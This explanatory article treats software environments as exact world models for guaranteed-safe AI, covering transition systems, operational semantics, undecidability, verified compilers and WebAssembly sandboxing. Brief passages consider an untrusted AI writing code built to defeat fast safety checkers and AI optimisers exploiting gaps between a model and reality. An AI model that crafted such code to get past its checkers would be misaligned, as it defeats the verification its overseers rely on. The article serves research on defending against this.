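# Software environments as exact world models for guaranteed-safe AI

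## What it means for software to be its own world model

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of approaches to AI safety in which an AI system comes with a mathematical argument that its behaviour stays within stated limits. The name comes from a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024). *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that testing alone cannot give enough confidence in a powerful system, because testers can miss failures. For example, users got round ChatGPT's safety precautions within a day of its release, even though evaluators had spent several months testing it.

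The approach has three parts. A *world model* is a mathematical description of what follows from each action an AI might take. A *safety specification* states precisely which behaviours are acceptable. A *verifier* establishes that the specification holds in the model.

Suppose an AI manages the login service of a company's server. The world model then describes what the server does with each message it can receive. The specification might be that nobody gains access without valid credentials. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) use this example in *Provably safe systems*, a forerunner of the framework, and consider it quite easy to write down formally. The verifier could be a *proof checker*, a small program that tests whether each step of a formal proof is valid. Tegmark and Omohundro note that the checker for the Metamath proof language takes 300 lines of Python. Because the checker tests every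 step, even an untrusted AI can supply the proof.

In the formal version, a policy chooses actions based on past observations. The world model takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and model, and the verifier computes or estimates that number. The result is relative to the model, so Dalrymple and colleagues want the model to cover all the AI's future effects that are relevant to the specification and, where it cannot be precise, to allow too many possible outcomes rather than too few.

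Most applications have trouble meeting that requirement. The paper's examples include a medical diagnosis agent, which needs a model of human physiology and disease, and a climate agent, which needs a model of the climate under various interventions. Code, networks and enclosed computation are much easier to model because people made their rules and can write them out in full.

### States, actions and what "exact" means

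The usual mathematical model of software is a transition system: a set of states, a set of actions, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each state and action. A model of the login service can have five states (no wrong attempts, one, two, locked, and open) and two actions (entering the right password and entering a wrong one). Each wrong password raises the count, and the third locks the account. The right password opens a session from any of the first three states, and neither action changes the locked or open state. This model is small enough that checking all ten transitions proves that the only way into the open state is the right password. Real systems have far too many states to list, so proofs about them cover whole classes of states at once.

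An *exact model* permits precisely the behaviours the real system can show, at a stated level of detail. If a model leaves out something the system can do, such as accept a forgotten maintenance password, a proof about the model may be false of the system. Including things the system cannot do is a less serious error, because proofs about the model still hold for the system, but some specifications that are true of the system will be impossible to prove.

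It is therefore tolerable for a model to allow more behaviour than the real system has, and Dalrymple and colleagues call a model that errs only in this way a *sound abstraction*. For every step the real system can take, the model must be able to take a matching step from the matching state. In software verification, a *refinement* proof shows the same thing, that a simpler description allows everything the detailed system can do. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs, make this kind of claim when they write that its binary code implements the behaviour in its abstract specification "and nothing more".

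A model's level of detail matters as much as whether it matches the software. *A Deductive System for Contract Satisfaction Proofs* (2026) gives one program two transition systems. One follows the rules that software relies on, set by the *instruction set architecture* (the definition of a processor's instructions), and the other follows the hardware underneath. Both include a function for what an observer can see in each state. Even an exact model at the instruction level is not enough to answer questions about the hardware. Similarly, the five-state login model has no clock, so it cannot show whether the server takes longer to reject a password whose first letters are right.

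Sometimes the rules themselves leave a choice open. The remedy is *nondeterminism*, which means modelling the choice as a set of possibilities, without probabilities, and making the proof cover all of them. The manual for ARM processors, for instance, marks certain results as UNKNOWN, meaning that they can differ from one moment to the next and from one chip to another. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP*, examine a formal ARM model that represents every such result by a single fixed constant. In that model one could prove that an instruction always gives the same UNKNOWN value, but nobody should believe that about a real chip. A set of possible values would have blocked the proof. Murray and van Oorschot still think the model is good enough for its original purpose of showing that programs stay isolated from one another. They conclude that one can only ask whether a model matches reality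 with respect to a particular property.

Nondeterminism also limits what can be proved. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest it for human behaviour, which is too complex to model both accurately and legibly. But if a model allows the user to do anything, no one can use it to prove that the user will log out.

### Rules that people laid down

*Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang et al., 2026), a survey of over 400 works, sorts environments by the kind of law that governs them. In the digital world of code, file systems and network protocols, people can specify the transitions and check a prediction by running the program. The scientific world consists of systems that exist independently of human design, and researchers have to discover their dynamics by observation. For example, researchers must infer a next-state rule for a living cell from experiments, and the next experiment may contradict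 it. They can look up the rule for a programming language or, where the manual is vague, get the language's designers to decide.

Lee, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws a similar line between science and engineering. In science, the value of a model lies in how well it matches the physical system. In engineering, the value of the physical system lies in how well it matches the model. When a chip and its definition disagree, the engineer calls the chip faulty. For safety this helps only so far, since a login that opens because of a faulty chip is just as open. But it does help, because manufacturers design and test chips to fit the definition, and nobody can do that for a cell. (How far physical systems allow anything similar is in dispute: *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules.)

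Replacing software with a neural network that imitates it gives up the advantage of an exact model. *False Prophets* (2026) describes such networks. An agent sends a command, and the network predicts what the terminal would have printed. One, confusingly named Code World Model, learned from text records of shell sessions and program runs. Another, Qwen-AgentWorld (June 2026), covers seven kinds of environment, from terminals to graphical interfaces. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) contrasts these predictors with models that are themselves programs, which produce the next state by ordinary execution, the same way every time.

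Schwoebel, Semenec and colleagues (2026), in *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models*, compared programs written by a language model with direct prediction by a language model on three small simulated worlds whose true rules they had written by hand. The programs, which had passed a check, gave the exact state at every step in all 24 of their 20-step runs. The language model that predicted each next state directly made at least one error in each of its 24 runs.

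Their check, though, tested only whether a program had the right form, ran in an enclosed test environment and kept to certain declared conditions. When a weak model with 3 billion parameters wrote the programs, all of them passed, but none was right on every branch. A program that describes something else can describe it wrongly. The favourable case requires the program to be the very thing the AI acts on, not just a model written in code. A copy of the server's code, run under the same rules of execution, gives the server's next state because it *is* the server's next-state rule. Schwoebel and colleagues make much the same point about their simulated worlds, where the model an agent plans with and the environment it acts in can be the same program. Any remaining error then lies in the declared rules or in how the agent reads the state.

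### What a small error costs

For a model that is not exact, Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple bound. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a proof shows that the AI meets its specification in the model for n steps. The chance that the model is right at step one is at least 1 − ε. Given that, the chance that it is right at step two is again at least 1 − ε, and so on. Multiplying these together, the AI meets the specification in reality with probability at least

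(1 − ε)^n

A model that is right 999 times in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) supports a guarantee of only 0.999^1,000, or about 37%, over 1,000 steps (n = 1,000).

| Error per step (ε) | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 90% | 37% | under 0.01% |
| 0.00001 | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These figures are lower bounds on the chance of staying safe. The real chance may be much higher, because a wrong prediction need not lead to harm. But the bound depends on the "given that" condition in the derivation. If we know only that each step, taken by itself, goes wrong at most one time in a thousand, the errors might all fall in different runs. The lower bound is then 1 − nε, which is zero for a thousand steps.

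A more serious worry is that ε is an error rate, which makes most sense when errors occur at random. An attacker, or an AI searching hard for a plan that scores well, may find exactly the cases where the model and the world disagree. An average error rate measured in ordinary use then provides little assurance.

When ε = 0, the bound is 1^n, which equals 1 for a run of any length. With any positive ε, the bound approaches zero as n grows. Software is mathematically attractive because an exact model's guarantee does not weaken as the task gets longer, and there is no disagreement between the model and the environment for anyone to look for. But ε = 0 applies only to the program's rules, not to the machine that executes them.

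### Where program semantics falls among the levels

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ways of building a world model by how much safety each would give if it worked:

- Level 0: there is no world model, and assumptions about the world lie hidden in the training data and the design of the AI.
- Level 1: a trained black-box simulator serves as the model.
- Level 2: a machine-learned system generates causal models, and people can test whether it gives enough credence to models that humans have made.
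- Level 3: human experts have fully audited the causal models, which may have come from machine learning.
- Level 4: the models have formal proofs that they are sound abstractions of fundamental physical laws.
- Level 5: there is no world model, because the specification holds in all possible worlds.

The networks that imitate terminals are at Level 1. It is less obvious where to place a *formal semantics*, a mathematical definition of what every program in a language or every instruction of a processor does. The paper puts models that engineers write by hand at Level 4 or 5, at least in principle. Level 4 seems too high for a formal semantics, because proofs about C programs don't derive the chip's behaviour from quantum mechanics.

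Level 5 describes the network side of software rather well. A proof that the login service never opens without credentials, whatever sequence of messages arrives, assumes nothing about who sends them or what the senders want, so it holds for every possible world on the network. But the proof does assume that the processor follows its instruction set. The evidence for that assumption is closer to Level 3. Murray and van Oorschot report that the builders of the ARM model tested it extensively against a number of real processors. Dalrymple and colleagues allow a single system to mix levels, and software has to do so, with Level 5 for the network and something like Level 3 for the hardware.

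### Outputs, outcomes and a translation from C to Rust

Without a world model, one can only verify specifications that relate inputs to outputs, such as that a sorting program returns the same items in order. Dalrymple and colleagues often want to verify something about outcomes instead. Their example is a chatbot that must never give harmful advice. Whether advice does harm depends on many facts about the world, so nobody can tell just by reading the transcript.

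In software, many outcomes of an AI's output are states of the computer. If an agent outputs a command to delete a file, the missing file is an outcome, and a model of the file system predicts it exactly. If the file held the payroll and the firm cannot pay its staff on Friday, that is also an outcome, but a model of the file system does not cover it. An exact software model therefore extends the guarantee from the AI's text to the state of the computer, but not to effects outside the computer.

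In one of the paper's examples, which is almost entirely software, a language model translates a program from C to Rust with guarantees. The specification requires the two programs to be equivalent in the relevant program state and the Rust program to be free of certain classes of vulnerability. The world model consists only of constraints on the program's inputs and a *threat model*, which states what an attacker can and cannot do. By comparison, the world model for a self-driving car includes other road users, the weather, the time of day and people's preferences.

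The short list of assumptions about the world is slightly misleading because it leaves out most of the model. Stating that a C program and a Rust program are equivalent requires a definition of what programs in each language do. That definition makes up most of the model, but it counts as part of the languages, so the list only covers who may send what to the program.

### What the proof takes for granted

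A proof about software depends on a *trusted computing base*, which is all the software and hardware that the proof assumes to be correct without proving it. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* describes one in unusual detail. The proofs assume that about 340 lines of assembly code in the ARM version and about 1,200 lines of startup code are correct, that the hardware works to specification and has not been tampered with, and that no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. On some processors, they do not have to assume that the compiler, which turns the C code into machine instructions, is correct, because an automatic tool verifies its output. The proofs also depend on the program that checks them, but the developers say that anyone worried about the proof should worry about the other assumptions first.

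A list like this lets an auditor check a few specific points instead of many thousands of lines, but it does not give the probability that each point holds. Murray and van Oorschot insist that a proof applies only to the formal model, and that even a model of the instruction set is an idealisation. If an assumption fails in the field, the system may be wide open to attack even though the theorem remains true. Exact semantics makes the bound's ε zero if the trusted computing base behaves as assumed, but the probability that it does must be estimated by means other than the proof.

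### "Pure cyber" and its exclusions

ARIA, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, has made the boldest recent claim for software as a complete model. Its programme on AI and mathematical proof now starts with cybersecurity. Ammann's programme thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, ranks systems by difficulty, starting with pure software and moving on to systems that depend on microelectronics, physical dynamics and chance.

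*Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), ARIA's £20 million call for proposals, defines "pure cyber" as "operations conducted by sending bits through wires". The term covers the behaviour of code running on hardware that an attacker can reach over a network or a bus (the wiring between a computer's components). ARIA infers from this that the attack surface, meaning all the places where an attacker can try something, is "bounded and, in principle, fully characterisable". An attacker succeeds by finding an input that drives the system into a state its designers did not intend. ARIA argues that no such input exists if the designers specify all the permitted behaviours and prove that the code keeps to them.

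The definition leaves out four kinds of attack:

- social engineering, which works by deceiving people
- system misconfiguration
- supply-chain compromise, where someone tampers with a component before it reaches the user
- physical *side channels*, effects such as power use that reveal information and that the model leaves out

ARIA calls these real and consequential and wants other defences against them. It estimates that pure-cyber attacks account for 30–40% of the worldwide cost of cyberattacks, which implies that most of the cost comes from other attacks. The pure-cyber share may be even smaller, because ARIA excludes phishing, social engineering and supply-chain compromise from it but does not mention misconfiguration or side channels.

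Misconfiguration differs from the other three because the gap is in the specification. A settings file is made of bits, and an exact model predicts just what the machine will do with it, but somebody has configured the machine to do something they did not want. A better model would not fix this. ARIA acknowledges that even within pure cyber, the specification may be incomplete, the threat model may omit real attacks, and assumptions in the trusted computing base may fail. It is therefore also funding a team of attackers to try to break whatever the other teams have proved.

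The claim holds only "in principle" partly because, as ARIA concedes, many systems do not have a formal semantics yet. The behaviour of a processor, for example, is typically described in prose documents hundreds of pages long, with ambiguities that are discovered when two implementations behave differently. Although people made these rules, they still have to express them mathematically before they can prove theorems from them.

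## How a language definition becomes a model that can be run, searched and proved about

Computer scientists mostly use *operational semantics* to express the rules of a programming language mathematically. It describes a program's behaviour as a series of steps. A state records the value of every variable, and each rule gives the next step for one kind of command. Applying the rules to a program produces a transition system like the one for the login service.

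Take a program that moves t units from balance a to balance b, provided that a holds enough:

```
if t <= a {
    a := a - t
    b := b + t
}
```

All three variables are 8-bit numbers, so each holds a whole number from 0 to 255. The specification is that the total, a + b, stays the same.

### Four rules and one run

A language this small needs only four rules. Below, ⟨P, s⟩ means program P remains to be run in state s, the arrow marks one step, and s[x ↦ v] is s with variable x set to v.

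- **Condition true:** ⟨if c { P } Q, s⟩ → ⟨P Q, s⟩, when c holds in s.
- **Condition false:** ⟨if c { P } Q, s⟩ → ⟨Q, s⟩, when c does not hold in s.
- **Assignment:** ⟨x := e Q, s⟩ → ⟨Q, s[x ↦ v]⟩, where v is the value of e in s.
- **Arithmetic:** the value of a sum or difference is its remainder after division by 256 (written "mod 256").

The arithmetic rule reflects what processors do when a result needs more than eight bits: they keep the lowest eight and drop the rest. Here is the run that starts from a = 200, b = 100 and t = 200:

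| Step | Rule | Program left to run | a | b | t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | all of it | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 1 | Condition true | both assignments | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| 2 | Assignment | b := b + t | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| 3 | Assignment | nothing | 0 | 44 | 200 |

The sum 100 + 200 is 300, which does not fit, so b becomes 300 − 256 = 44. The total has fallen from 300 to 44. The program followed its rules exactly, so anyone who expected 300 had a wrong model of "+".

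Its meaning also varies between languages. In C, an unsigned 8-bit variable would end up holding 44. In Rust, a debug build would stop with an error, while a release build would by default continue with 44. Python's whole numbers have no upper limit, so Python would give 300. Anyone proving that a Rust program is equivalent to a C program therefore has to decide which kind of Rust build the proof covers.

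### Deriving the missing condition

Working backwards through the program shows what it needs in order to conserve the total. Call the starting total N, and treat it as an ordinary number with no upper limit. At the end, we want

a + b = N

Before the second assignment, b still has its old value, so the requirement at that point is

a + ((b + t) mod 256) = N

Before the first assignment, a has its old value too, and the requirement is

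((a − t) mod 256) + ((b + t) mod 256) = N

The program only gets this far if t ≤ a, so a − t lies between 0 and 255 and does not wrap round. Since N is a + b, the requirement reduces to (b + t) mod 256 = b + t. That is true exactly when

b + t ≤ 255

With this condition, the total is conserved when t ≤ a, because the new total is (a − t) + (b + t) = a + b. If t > a, the program changes nothing, so the total stays the same. Conservation fails only when t ≤ a and b + t > 255, and the total then falls by exactly 256.

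Adding the test `b + t <= 255` would not repair the program, because in this language the sum wraps round before the comparison. In the run above, the program would compare 44 with 255 and go ahead. The programmer has to write `t <= 255 - b`, which cannot wrap. In C, the first test happens to work for 8-bit variables, because C converts them to a larger type before adding, but the equivalent test on unsigned 64-bit variables is useless. A formal semantics distinguishes the ordinary addition in the specification from the machine addition in the program.

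A slightly stronger condition, that a + b ≤ 255 at the start, makes any number of transfers safe. Since t ≤ a, we have b + t ≤ a + b ≤ 255, so the transfer conserves the total. The total is therefore still at most 255, and the next transfer is safe for the same reason, in either direction. A condition that every step preserves is called an *invariant*, and it lets a short proof cover a server that runs for years.

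### One case, every case in turn, every case at once

An exact model can be used in three ways, which differ in how many cases they cover:

| Use | Coverage | 8-bit balances | 64-bit balances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run the model | One case | 1 of 2^24 cases | 1 of 2^192 cases |
| Search exhaustively | Every case in turn | Seconds | Impossible |
| Prove, or run symbolically | Every case at once | A few lines of algebra | The same lines, with 2^64 in place of 256 |

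Three 8-bit variables have 2^24 = 16,777,216 combinations of values. At a million cases a second, a computer can try them all in 17 seconds. It would find that 2,796,160 of them, or about one in six, lose 256 units.

With so many bad cases, ten tests drawn uniformly at random from all the combinations would find the fault about 84% of the time. But people tend to test with everyday values, while an attacker would go straight to the large ones. If every balance and transfer in the tests is below 100, b + t never reaches 256, and no number of such tests will find the fault.

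With 64-bit balances there are 2^192 combinations, or about 6 × 10^57. A machine that checked a billion billion combinations a second would need about 2 × 10^32 years. Every additional bit of memory doubles the number of states, a problem called *state explosion*.

Programs that run at the same time make it worse, because the model has to allow for every order in which their steps can happen. Two copies of the transfer program, with three steps each, can interleave in 20 ways, and ten copies in about 4 × 10^24. In some of the 20, both copies check that a holds 200 units before either has taken them, and then both take them.

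Symbolic execution applies the same rules but keeps a, b and t as symbols instead of listing their values. The condition splits the run into two paths. If t > a, nothing changes. If t ≤ a, the final balances are a − t and (b + t) mod 2^64. An automatic solver then either finds values that break conservation or shows that there are none. The two paths cover all 2^192 cases. However, thirty conditions in a row can produce 2^30 paths, about a billion, and a loop can produce infinitely many. A person or a program then has to find an invariant.

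Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from Level 0 (no quantitative guarantee) to Level 10, and consider only Levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Ad hoc tests are at Level 1. A search that can measure how much of the state space it has left uncovered is at Level 8. A proof that the probability of failure is zero is at Level 9, and a proof short enough for people to read and check is at Level 10. The algebra above reaches Level 10, but few proofs about real software are so short. A completed exhaustive search belongs at Level 9, because it leaves no case in which the specification could fail.

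### Getting all three from one definition

Engineers used to write a language's interpreter, its analysis tools and its formal model separately, and the three could disagree. The K framework, a system for defining languages, generates the tools from a single definition. *Compiling by Proving* (2025) lists the three parts of such a definition:

- a configuration, which is a set of nested cells that hold the program's state
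- the syntax of the language
- rules for rewriting the configuration, some with side conditions

For the transfer program, one cell would hold the commands still to run and another would hold the three variables. Rules for real languages look much the same but have more conditions. For example, in K's definition of the Ethereum Virtual Machine, which runs programs on the Ethereum blockchain, one rule lets an instruction proceed only if it wouldn't take more values from the machine's stack than the stack holds or add more than it has room for.

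From a language's rules, K derives an interpreter that runs programs, a symbolic model checker that searches their behaviours, and a deductive verifier that proves properties of them, according to *P4K* (2018), a K definition of the P4 language for programming network switches. K can also check whether programs in two different languages are equivalent, which a guaranteed translation from C to Rust needs. According to *K-ESBMC* (2026), which defines a language for industrial controllers, researchers have used K to write complete executable semantics for C, Java, JavaScript and the Ethereum Virtual Machine.

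Running the definition is also the main way to find out whether it is right, because no theorem can show that a set of rules matches what a language's designers meant or what its users rely on. Researchers can run the derived interpreter on many test programs and compare the results with those of existing implementations. The prover uses the same rules as the interpreter, so these tests are also evidence for the model behind the proofs. A rule that no test program exercises may still be wrong.

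The tools may also contain errors. *Minuska* (2024) describes a version of K's interpreter that outputs, with each run, a formal proof that the run followed the language's rules. A simple proof checker based on Metamath checks this proof and can catch an error in that run, so nobody has to trust the interpreter. *Skeletal Semantics and their Interpretations* (2018) instead offers a general theorem that the verifiers derived from a definition are correct, which rules out such errors in advance. The Coq proof assistant can check this theorem.

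### What no program can decide

The transfer program always stops within three steps. Many programs, however, contain loops that may never end. Deciding whether a program will eventually stop on a given input is called the *halting problem*, and no program can solve it for every program and input.

Alan Turing argued that no program can always decide whether a given program stops on a given input. If such a program D existed, someone could write a program G that takes the code of any program and uses D to check whether that program stops when given its own code. G loops forever if D outputs yes and stops if D outputs no. When G is given its own code, it does the opposite of what D outputs, so D is wrong about G and cannot exist.

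Rice's theorem extends the result to almost every question about what programs do. If a property depends on a program's behaviour rather than its text, and some programs have it while others don't, then no program can decide, for every program, whether the property holds. *A Programming Language Oriented Approach to Computability* (2014) gives the example of leaving a certain part of memory untouched, which a security engineer might want to establish. Both results now have computer-checked proofs that don't use Turing's self-reference. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) derives them from the fact that no program can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers.

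Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, applies this to a checker that must decide whether to run code written by an AI. The code must never perform a forbidden operation. Running a program for long enough will reveal any violation, but no sound method can confirm every program that keeps the rule. Pérez-Acle's example is a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem in November 2026.

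Real computers are finite, so every question about their behavior is decidable in principle. A machine with m bits of memory has at most 2^m states. If it runs for 2^m steps without outside input and without breaking the rule, it must have returned to an earlier state, so it will repeat the same loop forever and never break the rule. Pérez-Acle shows that this helps little in the worst case. For any checker, someone can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. The only way to be right about this program is to take about as long as it is allowed to run, which is infeasible for any realistic m when the limit is 2^m steps.

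Pérez-Acle built such programs against eight checkers, with limits of 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that simulated the whole run was right, and the seven faster ones were wrong every time. Random programs were much easier to check. Of 2.2 million, 1.6% were unsafe, and a 128-step test run caught every unsafe one that Pérez-Acle could identify. So the theoretical limit matters most when the author of the code is trying to defeat the checker. An untrusted AI may be such an author, so the results for random programs are not reassuring in that case.

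### Designing programs to be provable

These theorems apply to checkers that must give the right answer about *every* program. Such a checker is unnecessary, because it is enough to accept only programs that come with a proof and reject the rest. It is still possible to prove that the transfer program conserves the total, and to require programmers to write code whose properties can be proved.

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, make this reply for AI systems as a whole. They accept that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary AI always behaves acceptably. But they argue that developers can build infinitely many systems with guarantees by starting from a finite set of proven components and operations and combining them in ways that preserve the proved property. Tegmark and Omohundro propose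 that powerful hardware should run only code that carries a proof. An AI may take a long time to find the proof, but checking it is quick.

Such a checker also rejects some safe programs. Pérez-Acle proves that any sound set of rules leaves out infinitely many safe programs, including one about as long as the rules themselves. In practice, crude rules can reject a large share of them. Pérez-Acle tested one crude rule on tiny finite models, in which the right answer is always computable. The rule accepted only models that did not contain the forbidden operation at all. It accepted no unsafe models, and it accepted 72% of the safe models with three states but only 47% of those with five.

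Rejecting a safe program matters less if its author can rewrite it. A programmer whose loop is too hard to analyse can often add a counter that stops it after a thousand rounds. Melo and colleagues want AI systems to have a similar limit, so that they always stop. They point out that a language model normally produces each output in a fixed amount of computation, but that it is no longer guaranteed to stop when developers run it in a loop as an agent.

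A guarantee that a program stops is not enough to make questions about its output decidable. For example, a program that reports whether a given even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes always stops, but whether it always reports "yes" is Goldbach's conjecture again. The question becomes decidable if the inputs have a fixed length, but checking all 2^L inputs of L bits is intractable, as the preprint *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (2024) acknowledges.

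A safe system may also have no proof short enough to find or store. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that because computers have finitely many states, somebody can violate any safety property that has no proof. That is correct if a proof may be as long as a list of all the states, but it doesn't show that a shorter proof exists. Provable software needs a structure that keeps its proofs short, such as small parts with simple invariants.

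### From source code to instructions

Processors execute compiled code, so a compiler bug could make a property proved about the source code false of the running program. An exact model of the running program needs a semantics for each layer, from source code to machine code, and theorems that connect them.

The best-known theorem of this kind belongs to CompCert, a C compiler that Xavier Leroy and colleagues developed at Inria, the French computer science institute. Suppose that CompCert translates a source program S into an assembly program T without reporting an error. Suppose also that S never does anything that the C language leaves undefined, such as writing past the end of an array. Then

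behaviours(T) ⊆ behaviours(S)

In words, everything that T can observably do is something that S was allowed to do. Observable behaviour here means the program's inputs and outputs, and whether it stops or runs forever. The theorem has ⊆ instead of = because C leaves some choices open, such as the order in which to evaluate the parts of certain expressions, and the compiler is free to pick one. It is thus a refinement theorem, and any proof that S never produces a bad output also holds for T. It makes no promise about running time, or about source programs with undefined behaviour. (Researchers have found bugs around CompCert, in places that the theorem does not cover.)

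The proof works by simulation. It defines when a state of the source program *matches* a state of the translated one, then shows that matching states stay matched as the two programs run, although one source step may correspond to several machine steps. CompCert translates in many small passes, each with its own simulation proof, and these proofs combine into the theorem for the whole compiler.

The instruction set is the layer below the compiler. Researchers have modelled the Arm and RISC-V instruction sets in Sail, a language designed for the purpose. They translated the Arm model from Arm's own machine-readable definition. RISC-V International, which maintains the RISC-V instruction set, has adopted the Sail model as its official formal definition. Like K, Sail generates several tools from one text: an emulator that runs programs, and definitions for use in proof assistants. The emulators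 can start Linux, which tests many instructions together.

The addition instruction on a 64-bit RISC-V processor reads two registers, adds their contents modulo 2^64, writes the result to a third register and moves on to the next instruction. It does not signal when a sum wraps round. In the transfer program, the addition leaves 300 in a register, which fits in 64 bits. The next instruction stores a single byte in memory, so it keeps only the last eight digits of 300 in binary (100101100). Those digits, 00101100, make 44, and the other 256 units are lost. One assignment in the source has become several instructions, and between the addition and the store, the register holds 300 while the balance in memory is still 100. The simulation proof has to allow for such in-between states.

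A proof about the compiler and an exact model of the processor may describe slightly different machines unless the two are explicitly linked. CompCert's theorem ends at a definition of assembly language that its developers wrote. Extending the theorem down to the Sail model requires proving that the two definitions agree about every instruction the compiler uses, and that the assembler, which turns assembly text into binary code, encodes those instructions correctly. When several processor cores share memory, it also requires a memory model, which lists the orders in which one core may see another's writes.

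### When a language model writes the model

Operational semantics gives a model only where a formal definition exists. Where there is none, an AI can write the model as a program from a description in words. In the experiment by Schwoebel and colleagues mentioned earlier, such programs stayed exact in every run, while a language model predicting step by step never did.

One of the three simulated worlds was a software project with a backlog, technical debt and bugs, in which each step might add a quarter of the debt, rounded down, to the number of bugs. Nobody could guess this rule, but a program that includes it applies it correctly every time. The language model was given the same rules but had to apply them afresh at each step. It made its first mistake within about two steps on average in two of the worlds, and after about eleven in the third.

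The language model had only 7 billion parameters and ran on a laptop, so its failures don't show what the leading models of 2026 can do. A stronger model would make fewer mistakes, but any that remained would still add up over a long run.

A conventional neural network did no better outside its training range. After training on 10,000 observed steps, it correctly predicted about half of a set of test cases chosen to exercise every rule, and almost none when the numbers were ten times larger. The program predicted all of them correctly. Prediction errors also made planning worse. In the project world, a planner that looked ahead with the program scored 7.5, the same as with the true rules, while a simple rule of thumb scored 5.0 and random actions scored 3.8. Planning with the language model's predictions scored 0, though partly because the software treated unreadable predictions as "nothing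 happens".

These advantages depend on having the rules. When the language model had to infer a program from examples of steps alone, accuracy on the test cases fell from 100% to 43%. Two other language models, one with 30 billion parameters, did no better. Schwoebel and colleagues attribute this to the data, because random actions rarely led to the states where the hidden rule about debt made a difference. In a further test, deliberately chosen actions identified the right rule among 108 candidates after 11 steps on average, while random actions never identified it in two of the five cases. Written rules also became harder to translate as their number grew. The 7-billion-parameter model's programs got every test case right with four interacting rules, but only 53% with eight and 15% with sixteen.

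The authors stress that a program that passes their check may still have the wrong rules. For example, a model of the transfer program in which b stops at 255 instead of wrapping round would pass a check that both balances always lie between 0 and 255. But for a = 200, b = 100 and t = 200, it would predict b = 255, while the real program gives 44.

Schwoebel and colleagues also had the language model write each program several times and compared the versions. Over 900 comparisons, disagreement with the majority identified every error and raised no false alarms. They note that the method fails if all the versions misread an ambiguous rule in the same way. For existing software, a developer can do a better test by running the real program beside the model and comparing their states. A single difference proves the model wrong, but agreement proves it right only if the developer tried every case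 or a proof covers the rest.

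## Sandboxes: making the environment small enough to model completely

An ordinary Linux program can request several hundred different services from the operating system. Some of them, such as starting another program, lead to many more requests. A model of everything the program might do would have to describe most of the computer.

A *sandbox* is an enclosed environment in which code can interact with the outside only through listed operations. Suppose a company has an AI write code to answer customers' messages, and runs the code in a sandbox with two operations, `read_message` and `send_reply`. The world model only has to describe what those two operations do. We can know without reading the code that it cannot delete the payroll file, because neither operation deletes files.

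Every program in this sandbox leaves the payroll file alone, so there is nothing to decide about individual programs, and Rice's theorem is not an obstacle. One proof about the sandbox covers any program later run in it, including one that nobody understands.

The hard part is proving that the code has no other way to act. WebAssembly does this by using a language that has no way to express other operations, and the seL4 kernel does it by controlling the hardware.

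### WebAssembly

WebAssembly is a low-level language that all major browsers can run. Compilers translate C, C++ and Rust programs into it. Any website can send WebAssembly code to a visitor's browser, so the designers had to assume that some of it would be hostile. They also published a formal semantics as part of the official standard, which is unusual for a language developed in industry.

The language is small. Watt (2018), in *Mechanising and Verifying the WebAssembly Specification*, counted 171 instructions, all of them variants of 28 basic operations, and wrote out the definition in about 700 lines for the proof assistant Isabelle. A state consists of the memories, functions and global variables of the loaded modules, the local variables of the current function, and the code still to run. Instructions take values from a stack and put their results back on it. For example, this program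 adds three numbers:

```
i32.const 4
i32.const 2
i32.const 1
i32.add
i32.add
```

The first addition replaces 2 and 1 with 3, and the second replaces 4 and 3 with 7. As in the transfer program, addition wraps around, here at 2^32.

**Validation.** A type checker examines each program before it runs. Each instruction has a type that lists what it takes from the stack and what it leaves there. The type of `i32.add` is [i32, i32] → [i32], so it needs two 32-bit whole numbers. If the stack holds a floating-point number and a whole number at that point, the program has no valid type, and the browser does not run it. The checker also rejects a program that calls function 7 in a module with only five functions. It always reaches an answer because it examines the program's text rather than its behaviour. As a result, it also rejects some harmless programs, such as one with a badly typed addition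 in a branch that never runs.

**Memory.** A module's memory is a single row of bytes, numbered from 0. Reading n bytes at address a succeeds only if

a + n ≤ size of the memory

Otherwise the program *traps*, or stops with an error. With 65,536 bytes of memory, a program can read four bytes at address 65,532 but not at 65,533. The "+" in this condition is ordinary addition. An engine that used 32-bit machine addition instead would accept some very large addresses, because the sum would wrap round to a small number.

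The condition protects everything outside the module's memory, but not the data inside it. A C program compiled to WebAssembly can still write past the end of one array and corrupt the next. It cannot overwrite a function's return address, a common target of attacks on C programs, because WebAssembly stores that address where the program cannot access it.

**Imports.** A module can interact with the wider system only through the imports and exports it declares. The surrounding program, or *host*, supplies the imported functions, which in the example are `read_message` and `send_reply`. The standard cannot define what these functions do, because they differ between hosts. Watt explains that the standard treats their behaviour as entirely nondeterministic, apart from restrictions that keep the WebAssembly state intact. Theorems about the language therefore hold for every host that meets these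 restrictions, but the company still needs a separate model of what `send_reply` does to its own systems.

### The soundness theorem and the errors in the draft

Validation is only useful if it still means something once the program is running. The type-soundness theorem establishes this in two parts, which Watt, in *Mechanising WebAssembly*, puts roughly as follows:

- **Preservation:** if a program P has type t and one step turns P into P′, then P′ also has type t.
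- **Progress:** if P is valid and is neither a finished list of values nor a trap, then some rule gives it a next step.

By induction, a valid program never reaches a state for which the language has no rule. In such a state, a real engine would do whatever its code happened to do, and a model based on the rules could not predict its behavior. The theorem doesn't show that a program stops or computes the right answer.

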